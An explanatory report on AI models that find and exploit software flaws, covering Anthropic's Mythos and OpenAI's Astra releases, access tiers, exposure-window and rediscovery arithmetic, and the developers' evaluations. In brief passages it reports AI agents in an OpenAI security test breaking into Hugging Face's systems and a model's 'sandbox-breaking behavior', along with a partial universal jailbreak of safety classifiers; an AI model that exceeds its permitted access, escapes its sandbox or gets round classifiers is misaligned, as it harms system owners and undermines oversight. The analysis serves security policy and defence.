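# Do AI models that find software flaws threaten critical software, and can outsiders measure the threat before release?

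## What are these models, and why were some of them withheld?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, including source code. The strongest now work as agents. Given a goal, they read files, run programs and continue based on the results, sometimes for days. They have become good at finding mistakes in software that an intruder could use. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at this to release to everyone, and gave it only to organisations it chose. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since limited access to its models' strongest security abilities in a similar way.

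Both defenders and attackers can use the ability to find software flaws. A hospital's security team may look for a flaw to repair it, while a criminal gang may look for the same flaw to break in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls such abilities "dual use" and gives this as the company's reason for blocking most security work on the models that anyone can buy.

### A flaw from its writing to its repair

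Suppose that in 2014 a volunteer writes a small library for opening scanned documents. A library is code that other programmers build into their own products. This one is free and works well, so it ends up in a hospital's records system and several thousand other systems. But the volunteer has left out a check in one part of the code. Ordinary documents open normally, but a document prepared in a particular way can make the computer run commands hidden inside it. A software flaw like this, which lets someone make the software do things its owner does not allow, is called a vulnerability.

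For twelve years nobody notices the flaw. It is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. Then a security researcher reads the code and sees the missing check. She cannot yet be sure that it matters, because some other part of the library might stop the bad document first. In that case her report would be a false positive, a reported vulnerability that isn't real. So she builds an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Hers is a harmless document that makes her own computer open the calculator.

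The researcher writes privately to the volunteer and gives him ninety days before she publishes the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. He confirms the flaw and writes a patch, a software change that removes it. The flaw receives a CVE number, its entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, and she publishes her account.

The hospital is still exposed. Its records system contains a copy of the old library, the supplier needs six weeks to send out an update, and the hospital's technicians then wait for a quiet weekend to install it. Until they do, the flaw is an N-day on their machines, meaning that it is publicly known and the library's maker has already fixed it. A patch protects only the computers where it is installed, and any attacker can now read about the flaw in the catalogue.

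A real case from the summer of 2026 began much as the invented one did. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes using a specialised security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to examine the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model found two unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI's researchers confirmed them and told Google privately, and Google issued a fix under the number CVE-2026-15903. Chrome keeps that code inside a protective enclosure, so one flaw alone would not have taken an intruder very far, but the second offered a way out of the enclosure.

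### Finding, exploiting and attacking

Finding a flaw and building an exploit are different skills, and many flaws never yield a working exploit. An attack on an organisation requires further steps. To harm the hospital, a gang would have to get the prepared document onto a machine there, move from that machine to the servers that hold the records, gain administrator permissions, avoid detection by whoever monitors the network, and then use that access, for example to lock the records and demand money. Anthropic calls a model's ability to carry out several of these stages, in addition to finding exploits, "agentic hacking".

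The distinction matters for reading the developers' danger ratings. OpenAI rates its models under internal rules called the Preparedness Framework, and the highest rating for cybersecurity is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can earn this rating by finding zero-days and building working exploits for them, without human help, in many real and well-defended critical systems. It can also earn the rating by planning and carrying out a complete attack of a new kind on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Exploits alone are therefore enough, and when OpenAI first gave a model this rating, the evidence it described consisted of exploits against targets including a browser and an operating system. The rating does not by itself show that the model can bring down an organisation.

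### Which software is critical

Some software matters more because so much else depends on it. An operating system controls everything that runs on a computer. A browser constantly opens pages from strangers. A mistake in a shared open-source library, like the one in the example, can spread to thousands of products whose owners may not know they use it. A cloud service holds the data and programs of many customers. Industrial control systems matter for another reason, which is that their failure can cut off water or power. They are operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches.

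Anthropic (2026) started its Cyber Mission, a programme to help defenders, with the last of these and with open-source code. The company measures importance by the number of people at risk. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that, for most of the organisations receiving Mythos, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### From the leak to Project Glasswing

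The public learned of Mythos by accident. On March 26, 2026, Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026) that two security researchers had found a draft announcement among close to 3,000 unpublished items in an unsecured store of Anthropic's files. Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing software. In the draft, the company called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it planned to let organisations strengthen their code before attackers had anything similar. It also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, so danger was not the only reason for withholding it.

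The concern was a little older. In February OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, one step below Critical and the first time it had given a model that rating. That month Anthropic had also acknowledged that its Claude Opus 4.6 could find unknown vulnerabilities in software already in use. Both companies had released those models anyway.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations. On April 7 it launched Project Glasswing, which let them use the model to defend their own software and the software that others depend on. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple; the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build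 or maintain critical software also received access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and another $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The listed price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, but only organisations in the programme could buy access.

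On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new members work in power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security standards first. The names of Glasswing's first dozen members are public, but later members are only partly known. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access.

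In the same announcement, Anthropic said everyone else had to wait because a general release would need safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. It said it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

### One model under two names

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic judged that its safeguards were good enough after all and released a new model in two versions. One of them, Claude Fable 5, went to the general public. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation for requests about hacking and most of biology and chemistry, and passed those requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It did not regard them as unbreakable. In a brief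 trial, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round them.

Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the cybersecurity blocks removed, and Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners access to it. Anthropic kept the traffic from both versions for 30 days to look for misuse. Within weeks, a US export-control directive forced the company to suspend both versions. It restored them after the government lifted the controls.

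OpenAI made a similar arrangement in August. Early that month it announced that it was delaying its next model, Astra, which had shown critical hacking ability in safety tests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. On August 10 it split Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered the company's general models without the outer filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. Approved individuals could join as well as organisations, provided they proved their identity, accepted monitoring and kept to authorised work.

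OpenAI ran its own test of the tiers, using requests for advanced attack techniques. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still declined them. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed most of them because it was trained differently.

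### From September to December 2026

On September 1 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, its first such rating for any model, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The model came out two days later. Organisations in Daybreak got access first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow within days. At launch the model would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers could use the advanced abilities, and Daybreak Blue was to get them next.

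Anthropic updated its own pair of models that same week. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described Fable 5.1 as generally available and Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners. Anthropic had mostly chosen which organisations could use Mythos, but on October 6 it began letting security teams apply through an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Glasswing became part of this programme, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Individual researchers could apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as responding to break-ins. Only organisations could apply for the tier that covers penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter checks on identity and security.

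The strongest models open to outsiders in December 2026 are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, again as one model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable 5.2. Organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programmes, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, and on November 30 Anthropic also opened it to verified security teams in the US public sector through a service on Amazon's government cloud. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, but Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

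OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a security model that the company introduced on November 5 and offers through Daybreak. OpenAI released its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use Astra from the first day, as could developers who build on OpenAI's systems.

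### Internal, restricted and public models

Some models are available only inside the company that developed them. Every new model goes through this stage, even if only for the weeks between training and release, and Astra was in it for most of August. Customers cannot misuse an internal model, but it may still do damage by itself. Earlier that summer, agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards stopped part of its training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation of its computers.

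Developers give access to a restricted model, such as Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber, to users they have chosen or vetted. The model blocks fewer of these users' requests, and in exchange they accept more monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out in June that this also gives developers some power over a whole industry, because they help decide which defenders can use the best tools. But Anthropic's business customers can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through a product called Claude Security without passing the company's vetting, as Pogorelec notes.

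Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are public models that have the dangerous ability, and their developers rely on filters and trained refusals to block access to it. As a result, a test of a public model may not measure the model named on the label. When someone asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit, the reply comes from Opus 4.8, so the test measures Opus 4.8's ability.

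## Why would finding flaws faster endanger organisations that run complex software?

Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their models because they expected attackers to profit from them before defenders could respond. Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Complex software contains many flaws that nobody has found yet.
2. AI models find such flaws, and build exploits for them, faster and more cheaply than people do.
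3. Attackers will get models with this ability.
4. Repairs are slow to reach the machines that need them.
5. So more organisations will be open to attack, and for longer.

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* made most of this argument in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The evidence supports some of the argument's premises much better than others.

### How many flaws are waiting

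Old and well-examined software almost certainly still contains unknown flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in a video library that is among the most thoroughly tested software in the world. For several years, each new release of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, fixed about 500 CVEs (publicly catalogued flaws). By September 2026 the number was close to 2,000, and TechSpot (2026) attributed the rise to flaws that AI systems had detected.

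Finding many flaws need not lead to many break-ins. Anthropic's researchers thought the video flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit, and according to Just Security, only 5 to 6% of discovered flaws have ever been exploited. But that share may be low partly because skilled attackers have been scarce, in which case it is a poor guide to the future. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most stages of an attack used to need a trained person, and that using AI for that work could produce far more attacks.

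### How fast and how cheap

Anthropic's clearest figures on speed concern N-days, which suit an attacker because the patch shows where the mistake was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked which ones looked exploitable. The model picked 40. They then asked it to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user complete control of the machine, and more than half of the attempts succeeded without human help after the first instruction. One exploit, which had to combine several flaws, took under a day and cost less than $2,000. They wrote that a skilled researcher has historically needed days to weeks for each flaw.

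These results are strong, but they don't show a complete attack. The exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an intruder would need another way in first. The two that Anthropic published also depend on a permission that most hardened machines switch off. Anthropic chose those two to show the model at its best, so $2,000 is the price of one impressive example, not an average. The researchers noticed that in a few cases the model referred to published instructions for exploiting the same flaw. When they had Mythos Preview look for Linux flaws that an attacker could use remotely, it found many but could not exploit any, even after several thousand scans.

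Human experts could also develop exploits fairly quickly. Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, reported that one private group of exploit developers finished more than 70% of its exploits within 31 days. The model's biggest effect may be to reduce the labour required. Forty attempts at once would occupy forty specialists, whereas a model needs only more computing time. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that the ability to build complete exploits had concerned Anthropic most, more than the ability to find flaws. The research group Epoch AI compared about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and agreed that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

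### Will attackers get such models?

Restricting access to a model delays the danger but does not prevent it. Just Security notes that Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within months, and that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

Tests of other models give a more mixed picture. In May, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws that public records linked to Mythos, telling each model which file to examine. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run, found none. Two months later, *HoF-Bench* (2026) used a larger set of 95 catalogued flaws that AI systems had discovered. Four passes with GPT-5.6 luna, which is not one of the strongest models, recovered 65 of them, and twelve passes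 divided among three inexpensive models recovered 70 for a total of $66. The gap between the two tests shows that results depend heavily on which flaws are chosen and how many passes are made. It does not measure two months of progress, because the tests used different flaws and procedures.

By November, searching for flaws had become very cheap. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), models searched the core of Windows for new flaws. OpenAI's Sol found 116 and Anthropic's Opus found 56. Open-weight models found far fewer, but one of them, DeepSeek, found 19 at about $11 each, and reporting those 19 would earn an estimated $68,000 in rewards. TechSpot reported in September that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects.

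All of these tests scored models only on finding flaws, so they are weak evidence of how well models build exploits. Carlini and colleagues called Claude Opus 4.6 extremely competent at finding flaws, but its success rate at building exploits unaided was close to zero. There is therefore better evidence that attackers will soon be able to find flaws easily than that they will soon be able to build exploits easily.

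### The exposure window

Just Security describes a lag of weeks to months between the release of a patch and its installation. One way to see why faster exploits matter is to calculate an exposure window, the period in which an attacker could use a publicly known flaw against a particular organisation:

exposure window = time until the patch is installed − time until an attacker has a working exploit

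Both times start on the day the patch comes out. Suppose an organisation installs patches after 30 days and an attacker needs 14 days to build an exploit. The window is 16 days. If a model cuts the attacker's time to one day, the window grows to 29 days, although the organisation has done nothing differently. The same change has quite different effects on faster and slower organisations:

| Patch installed after | Window if the exploit takes 14 days | Window if the exploit takes 1 day |
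|---|---|---|
| 7 days | none | 6 days |
| 30 days | 16 days | 29 days |
| 180 days | 166 days | 179 days |

The organisation that takes six months to patch was already open to attack for most of that time, and its period of exposure grows by only 8%. The one that patches within a week used to finish before any exploit existed, but is now exposed for six days after each such patch is released. A routine that used to be good enough may therefore no longer be. The slower organisation suffers in another way, because cheaper exploits let attackers use more of the flaws it has left open.

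Further speed can also help the attacker only a little, because going from one day to one hour adds less than a day to any of these windows. From then on, the length of the window depends almost entirely on how quickly organisations install patches. The organisation in the middle row would have to install patches after 17 days instead of 30 to get back to its old window of 16 days.

A zero-day leaves an organisation exposed for longer, because the attacker has the exploit before the patch exists. An exploit that is ready 60 days before the patch counts as minus 60, so an organisation that installs the patch 30 days after its release has been exposed for 90 days. It could not have avoided the first 60 days of exposure by patching.

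### What if defenders search first?

The main argument against the pessimistic conclusion is that defenders can start earlier than attackers if developers give them access first, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. Suppose a system contains 1,000 unknown flaws and an attacker would find 50 of them. If a defender searches independently and fixes 500 first, those repairs will on average include 25 of the flaws the attacker would have found, leaving the attacker with 25.

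*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the general formula. If the attacker finds A of a program's N flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to be left with A × (1 − D/N) flaws to exploit. With 1,000 flaws, of which the attacker finds 50 and the defender finds 500, that is 50 × (1 − 500/1,000), or 25. The formula assumes that one side finding a flaw doesn't make the other more likely to find it, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the defender fixes the flaws it finds.

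Their more interesting result is that when both sides improve together, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. If each finds 100 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker is left with 90 usable ones that the defender has missed. At 500 each, the attacker has 250. At 900 each, the number is back down to 90, and it reaches zero when both sides can find everything. This happens because the two sides mostly find different flaws at first, but with more searching, few flaws remain that only one side knows.

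This makes the drop from 50 to 25 less comforting. It compares a defender who searches with one who doesn't, while the attacker's ability stays the same. Suppose that before the new models, the attacker would have found 5 flaws and the defender 50, leaving the attacker with 4.75. If the models make both sides ten times as productive, the attacker finds 50 and the defender 500, leaving the attacker with 25, about five times as many as before. To bring that number back below 4.75, the defender would have to find more than 90% of all the flaws in the system. A head start helps only if the defender finds a very large share of the flaws during it.

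### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The number of flaws left to the attacker depends on what share of the attacker's finds the defender has also found and fixed. In the worked case, the defender had fixed half of the attacker's 50. If the two sides tend to notice the same mistakes, that share could be 90%, leaving the attacker 5. If they look in different places, the share could be close to zero, leaving the attacker nearly all 50. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might lead both sides to find more of the same flaws than human searchers had, which would favour the defender.

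Researchers had tried to measure this overlap, which they call rediscovery, well before the present models. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the records of more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often two independent parties had reported the same flaw. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The researchers had published somewhat higher rates for Chrome and Firefox that July, but revised them after finding, among other errors, that many of the Chrome duplicates were automatic reports from Google's own testing system.

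Ablon and Bogart, of the American research organisation RAND Corporation, studied the attackers' side in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They obtained data on 207 exploits from a private group that served as a stand-in for a government's hackers. The flaws behind these exploits remained publicly unknown for 6.9 years on average. The share of the group's flaws that other people found and published was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.7% over a typical year and 40% over the full 14 years of data, so a rediscovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers.

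Herr and colleagues compared people who all reported what they found, while Ablon and Bogart compared one secret collection with public knowledge. Neither study could compare defenders' discoveries with those of hostile attackers, and Ablon warned against applying RAND's results to dissimilar data. Still, apart from RAND's 40% over 14 years, these rates are far below the 50% in the worked case. If the defender had fixed only 12.7% of the flaws the attacker found, the attacker would still have about 44 of the 50. A 2015 economic model assumed an overlap of 9% for young software and 0.8% for mature software, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*.

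AI seems to be making it more common for different people to find the same flaw, at least among people who report flaws. In April 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles reports to the Linux kernel's security team, as saying that every day two people now found the same bug, which "never happened before". In May Tom's Hardware reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, had complained that researchers running the same tools on the same code were flooding the private security list with duplicates. The Linux kernel documentation now includes an instruction to treat any bug found with AI help as already public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day.

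None of these accounts gives a rate comparable to the 12.7%. They also describe people who reported what they found, and an attacker may use other tools. *HoF-Bench* gives some reason to think that the choice of model and the number of passes matter. On average, a single pass of a model found 68% of the flaws it found in four identical passes. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes, but all ten models together found at least 84. A defender who used only the best model would therefore have missed at least 19 flaws that other models could find. Using several models would catch many of these, and the benchmark's results suggest that this need not cost much.

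More overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find also makes slow repairs more dangerous. If a defender finds a flaw with a popular model and takes three months to fix it, an attacker with a similar model has a fair chance of finding the same flaw in the meantime.

### When there are too many flaws

The worked case assumed that 500 repairs removed half of the flaws. Suppose the system contains 100,000 flaws instead of 1,000, and each side finds as many as before. The defender's 500 repairs now remove 0.5% of the flaws, so on average the attacker can still use 49.75 of the 50 it found. Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* describes these cases as sparse and dense flaws. Each repair makes the software noticeably safer when flaws are sparse, but when they are dense the attacker can use another one.

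As Ablon pointed out, low rediscovery rates could mean that software has many flaws, or that it has few but they are hard to find. A much better searcher could find most of the flaws if there are few, but might take a very long time if there are many.

Two decades ago, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for evidence that searching for flaws was reducing the number left to find. If it were, the rate of discovery in any one version of a program should fall over time. Rescorla examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no reliable decline. A wider set of 1,391 flaws, grouped by the year in which they entered the software, showed a clear decline for only one of four years. Even on assumptions that favoured searching, half of the flaws would remain after about two and a half years. Rescorla warned that the data were poor and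 did not claim to have proved searching useless. A later dissertation by Ozment did find a falling rate of discovery in one system, OpenBSD, along with strong anecdotal evidence that different people independently find the same flaws.

The rise in Linux CVEs from 500 to almost 2,000 per release shows that earlier searchers missed many flaws, but it does not yet show how many remain. A better tool would produce a burst of discoveries whether the stock of flaws was large or nearly exhausted. A lasting fall in new finds, while equally good models kept searching, would suggest that defenders were using up the supply. New code complicates this test because programmers keep adding flaws while others remove them.

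### A repair can also help attackers

Rescorla raised a further difficulty that the arithmetic of searching first leaves out: publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

where p is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw by themselves, private damage is what they would do while nobody else knew of it, and public damage is what follows after publication. If public damage is 100 and private damage is 50, then p must be above two thirds. With p at 12.7%, the overall rate that Herr and colleagues measured, private damage would have to be almost seven times as large as public damage.

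If the new models make attackers likely to find the same flaws as defenders, p is higher and the case for fixing those flaws is stronger. But a model that turns a patch into an exploit within a day makes publication more damaging, because everyone who has not installed the patch is exposed for longer. In the worked case, the defender who fixes 500 flaws removes half of the attacker's secret flaws but also makes 500 flaws public. An organisation that installs the patches at once is much safer, but one that takes months may be worse off for a while, even though the software has improved.

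This doesn't make secrecy the better policy, because Rescorla's formula assumes that attackers may never find a flaw that a well-meaning researcher has found, and cheap models make that assumption less reliable. Rescorla recommended putting less effort into finding flaws and more into recovering from them, and using automatic patching more widely, which reduces the damage from publishing flaws.

### The comparison with fuzzers

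Anthropic expects defenders to win in the end, partly because of the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input and watch for crashes. Carlini and colleagues recall that when people first used fuzzers on a large scale, some feared attackers would find flaws faster with them. Attackers did, but fuzzers also became an ordinary part of defence, and a project called OSS-Fuzz now runs them continually on important open-source software. Google's Chrome team told Herr and colleagues that it used its own fuzzing system to find flaws before malicious people could. The 2015 economic model also supports the general idea. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* concluded that encouraging better discovery tools would drain attackers' stock of zero-days more efficiently than paying people to report flaws.

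The comparison with fuzzers works well for finding flaws but less well for exploiting them. A fuzzer reports that a program crashed, and a person still has to work out whether the crash matters and how to use it. Mythos Preview can often do that part too. This helps defenders decide which flaws are urgent, but it helps attackers more directly because they need a working exploit. Fuzzers also did not turn published patches into attacks within a day, so we can learn little from their history about the pressure on organisations that patch slowly.

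Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI developers release models carelessly, and that the transition would be "fraught" in any case. They expect defenders to do better in the long run, mainly by using models to remove flaws before new code ships. Garfinkel and Dafoe derived a similar curve, in which attackers gain first and defenders later, but neither group says when the turning point would come. Anthropic sells the models it expects defenders to need, which is a reason to treat its forecast with some care.

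A flaw removed before release never becomes an N-day, so nobody has to install a fix. Flaws in software already in use do require one. Anthropic advised organisations that run such software to turn on automatic updates wherever possible and to stop treating security fixes in shared libraries as routine maintenance. It also asked software makers to issue fixes sooner, outside their usual schedules if necessary, and to design them so that customers can install them without a restart.

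## What did the developers report?

Much of the case for worrying about these models rests on tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran themselves. Anthropic published its main account on April 7, 2026, the day it launched Project Glasswing. In it, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They could show only a small part of their evidence, because more than 99% of the flaws they found still had no patch.

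### Counting exploits and crashes

The most quoted result concerns Firefox. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs the code in web pages, and the next version fixed all of them. Anthropic had its models try to turn these flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

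Carlini and colleagues did not say how many attempts Mythos Preview made, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from its 181 exploits. Many of those exploits may also use the same few flaws. Even so, the gap between 2 and 181 is too large for these uncertainties to explain.

The target, described in a footnote, matters more for judging the danger. It was a test program that imitated one part of Firefox without the protective enclosure (the sandbox) that surrounds that part in the real browser. To attack an ordinary Firefox user, an intruder would also need a way out of the sandbox, as in the Chrome case.

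For a wider test, Anthropic used about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, the collection that fuzzers already examine continually. The researchers picked roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a program takes in data from outside, and gave each model one run at each. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-level scale, from a simple crash at level 1 to one that lets the attacker decide what the program does next at level 5. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 1 between 150 and 175 times and level 2 about 100 times, but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It reached level 5 on ten separate, fully patched targets.

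Ten in 7,000 is about one in 700, so a single run usually failed to take control of anything. But an attacker can make many runs and needs only one success against a program the victim uses. The earlier models never reached the top level.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this work. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, other developers will produce similar models without setting out to.

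### Why a new flaw is better evidence than an old one

Language models learn from public text, which includes descriptions of known flaws, the patches that fixed them and sometimes complete instructions for exploiting them. A model that exploits a known flaw may be repeating an answer from that text, as happened in a few of Anthropic's Linux tests. Mythos Preview also scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's older benchmarks, which were therefore saturated, meaning they could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

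Zero-days avoid both problems. Nobody had noticed these flaws, so the model could not have learned them from a description. It may still have learned the general type of mistake from other programs, but human experts work this way too, and recognising a familiar mistake in unfamiliar code is the skill that matters. The software's makers can also fix the flaws that the search finds.

However, a zero-day search cannot show how many flaws the model missed, because nobody knows how many the program contains. A test on 40 known flaws gives a success rate, but a search that finds 40 new ones could have found nearly all the flaws in the program or very few of them. Models are also harder to compare, because a flaw is no longer new once the first model's find becomes public.

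Researchers also have to check, case by case, that each flaw was unknown. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, counted 18 published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. He attributed this mainly to the time that findings spend waiting at Anthropic. The count is weak evidence of memorisation.

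### The search for new flaws

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated computer without internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported a flaw, with a demonstration, or reported that it had found none. To keep many copies of the model from finding the same flaw, the researchers gave each copy a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed each report and discarded those that were mistaken or unimportant.

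The researchers looked mainly for memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Standard tools detect such errors automatically, which makes false positives rare. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, all were real. No comparable tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that admits someone without a password. Mythos Preview also reported many logic flaws, but the researchers acknowledged that they could not confirm these with nearly the same certainty.

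About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. That flaw was the most serious one the model found in OpenBSD. An attacker could use it to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary network connections, which could take a company's network offline, but not to read or change anything. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers warned against quoting that price because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

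Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, the video library with the 16-year-old flaw, cost about $10,000. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps the virtual computers of different cloud customers apart, but it could not build a working exploit for that flaw.

The most serious case that Anthropic could describe in full was in FreeBSD, another operating system. A 17-year-old flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that used a common file-sharing service, without an account on it. Mythos Preview found the flaw and built an exploit for it in several hours, with no human help after the first request. The exploit was easier than most because several protections that normally stop this kind of attack did not cover that code. An outside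 company had also shown that Opus 4.6, an older model, could exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it, so Mythos Preview's advantage in this case was that it needed no guidance.

Carlini and colleagues gave less evidence for their browser claims. They wrote that Mythos Preview had exploited flaws in every major browser, but they withheld the details because none of those flaws had a patch. Their most alarming example is a web page that lets an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system. The model built the first part of that exploit alone, and the researchers then worked with it to make the exploit more severe. They also reported that Anthropic engineers without security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning, but they did not say how often such requests failed.

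### The human check on 198 reports

Anthropic claimed to have found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. The model had assigned those ratings, so the company hired security professionals to check some of them. They reviewed 198 reports, and their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

With only 198 reports, the 89% could be somewhat too high or too low by chance. The usual estimate of that uncertainty starts from the standard error:

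√(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) ≈ 0.022

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.4 percentage points either way, or a range of roughly 85% to 93%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate when a share is close to 100%, gives 84% to 93%. If the 198 were a random sample of the findings, the agreement rate for all the findings would probably lie in that range.

The 198 reports were probably not a random sample. Anthropic sent the most severe findings to its contractors first, so the 198 may include few minor or doubtful ones. Agreement may also be more likely on memory-safety flaws than on logic flaws, so the rate would change if the remaining thousands had a different mix of the two. Reports about the same project are likely to be right or wrong together, so the 198 provide less information than 198 unrelated reports would. The interval doesn't account for any of these problems.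 Carlini and colleagues also did not say whether the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, which could have moved their ratings closer to the model's.

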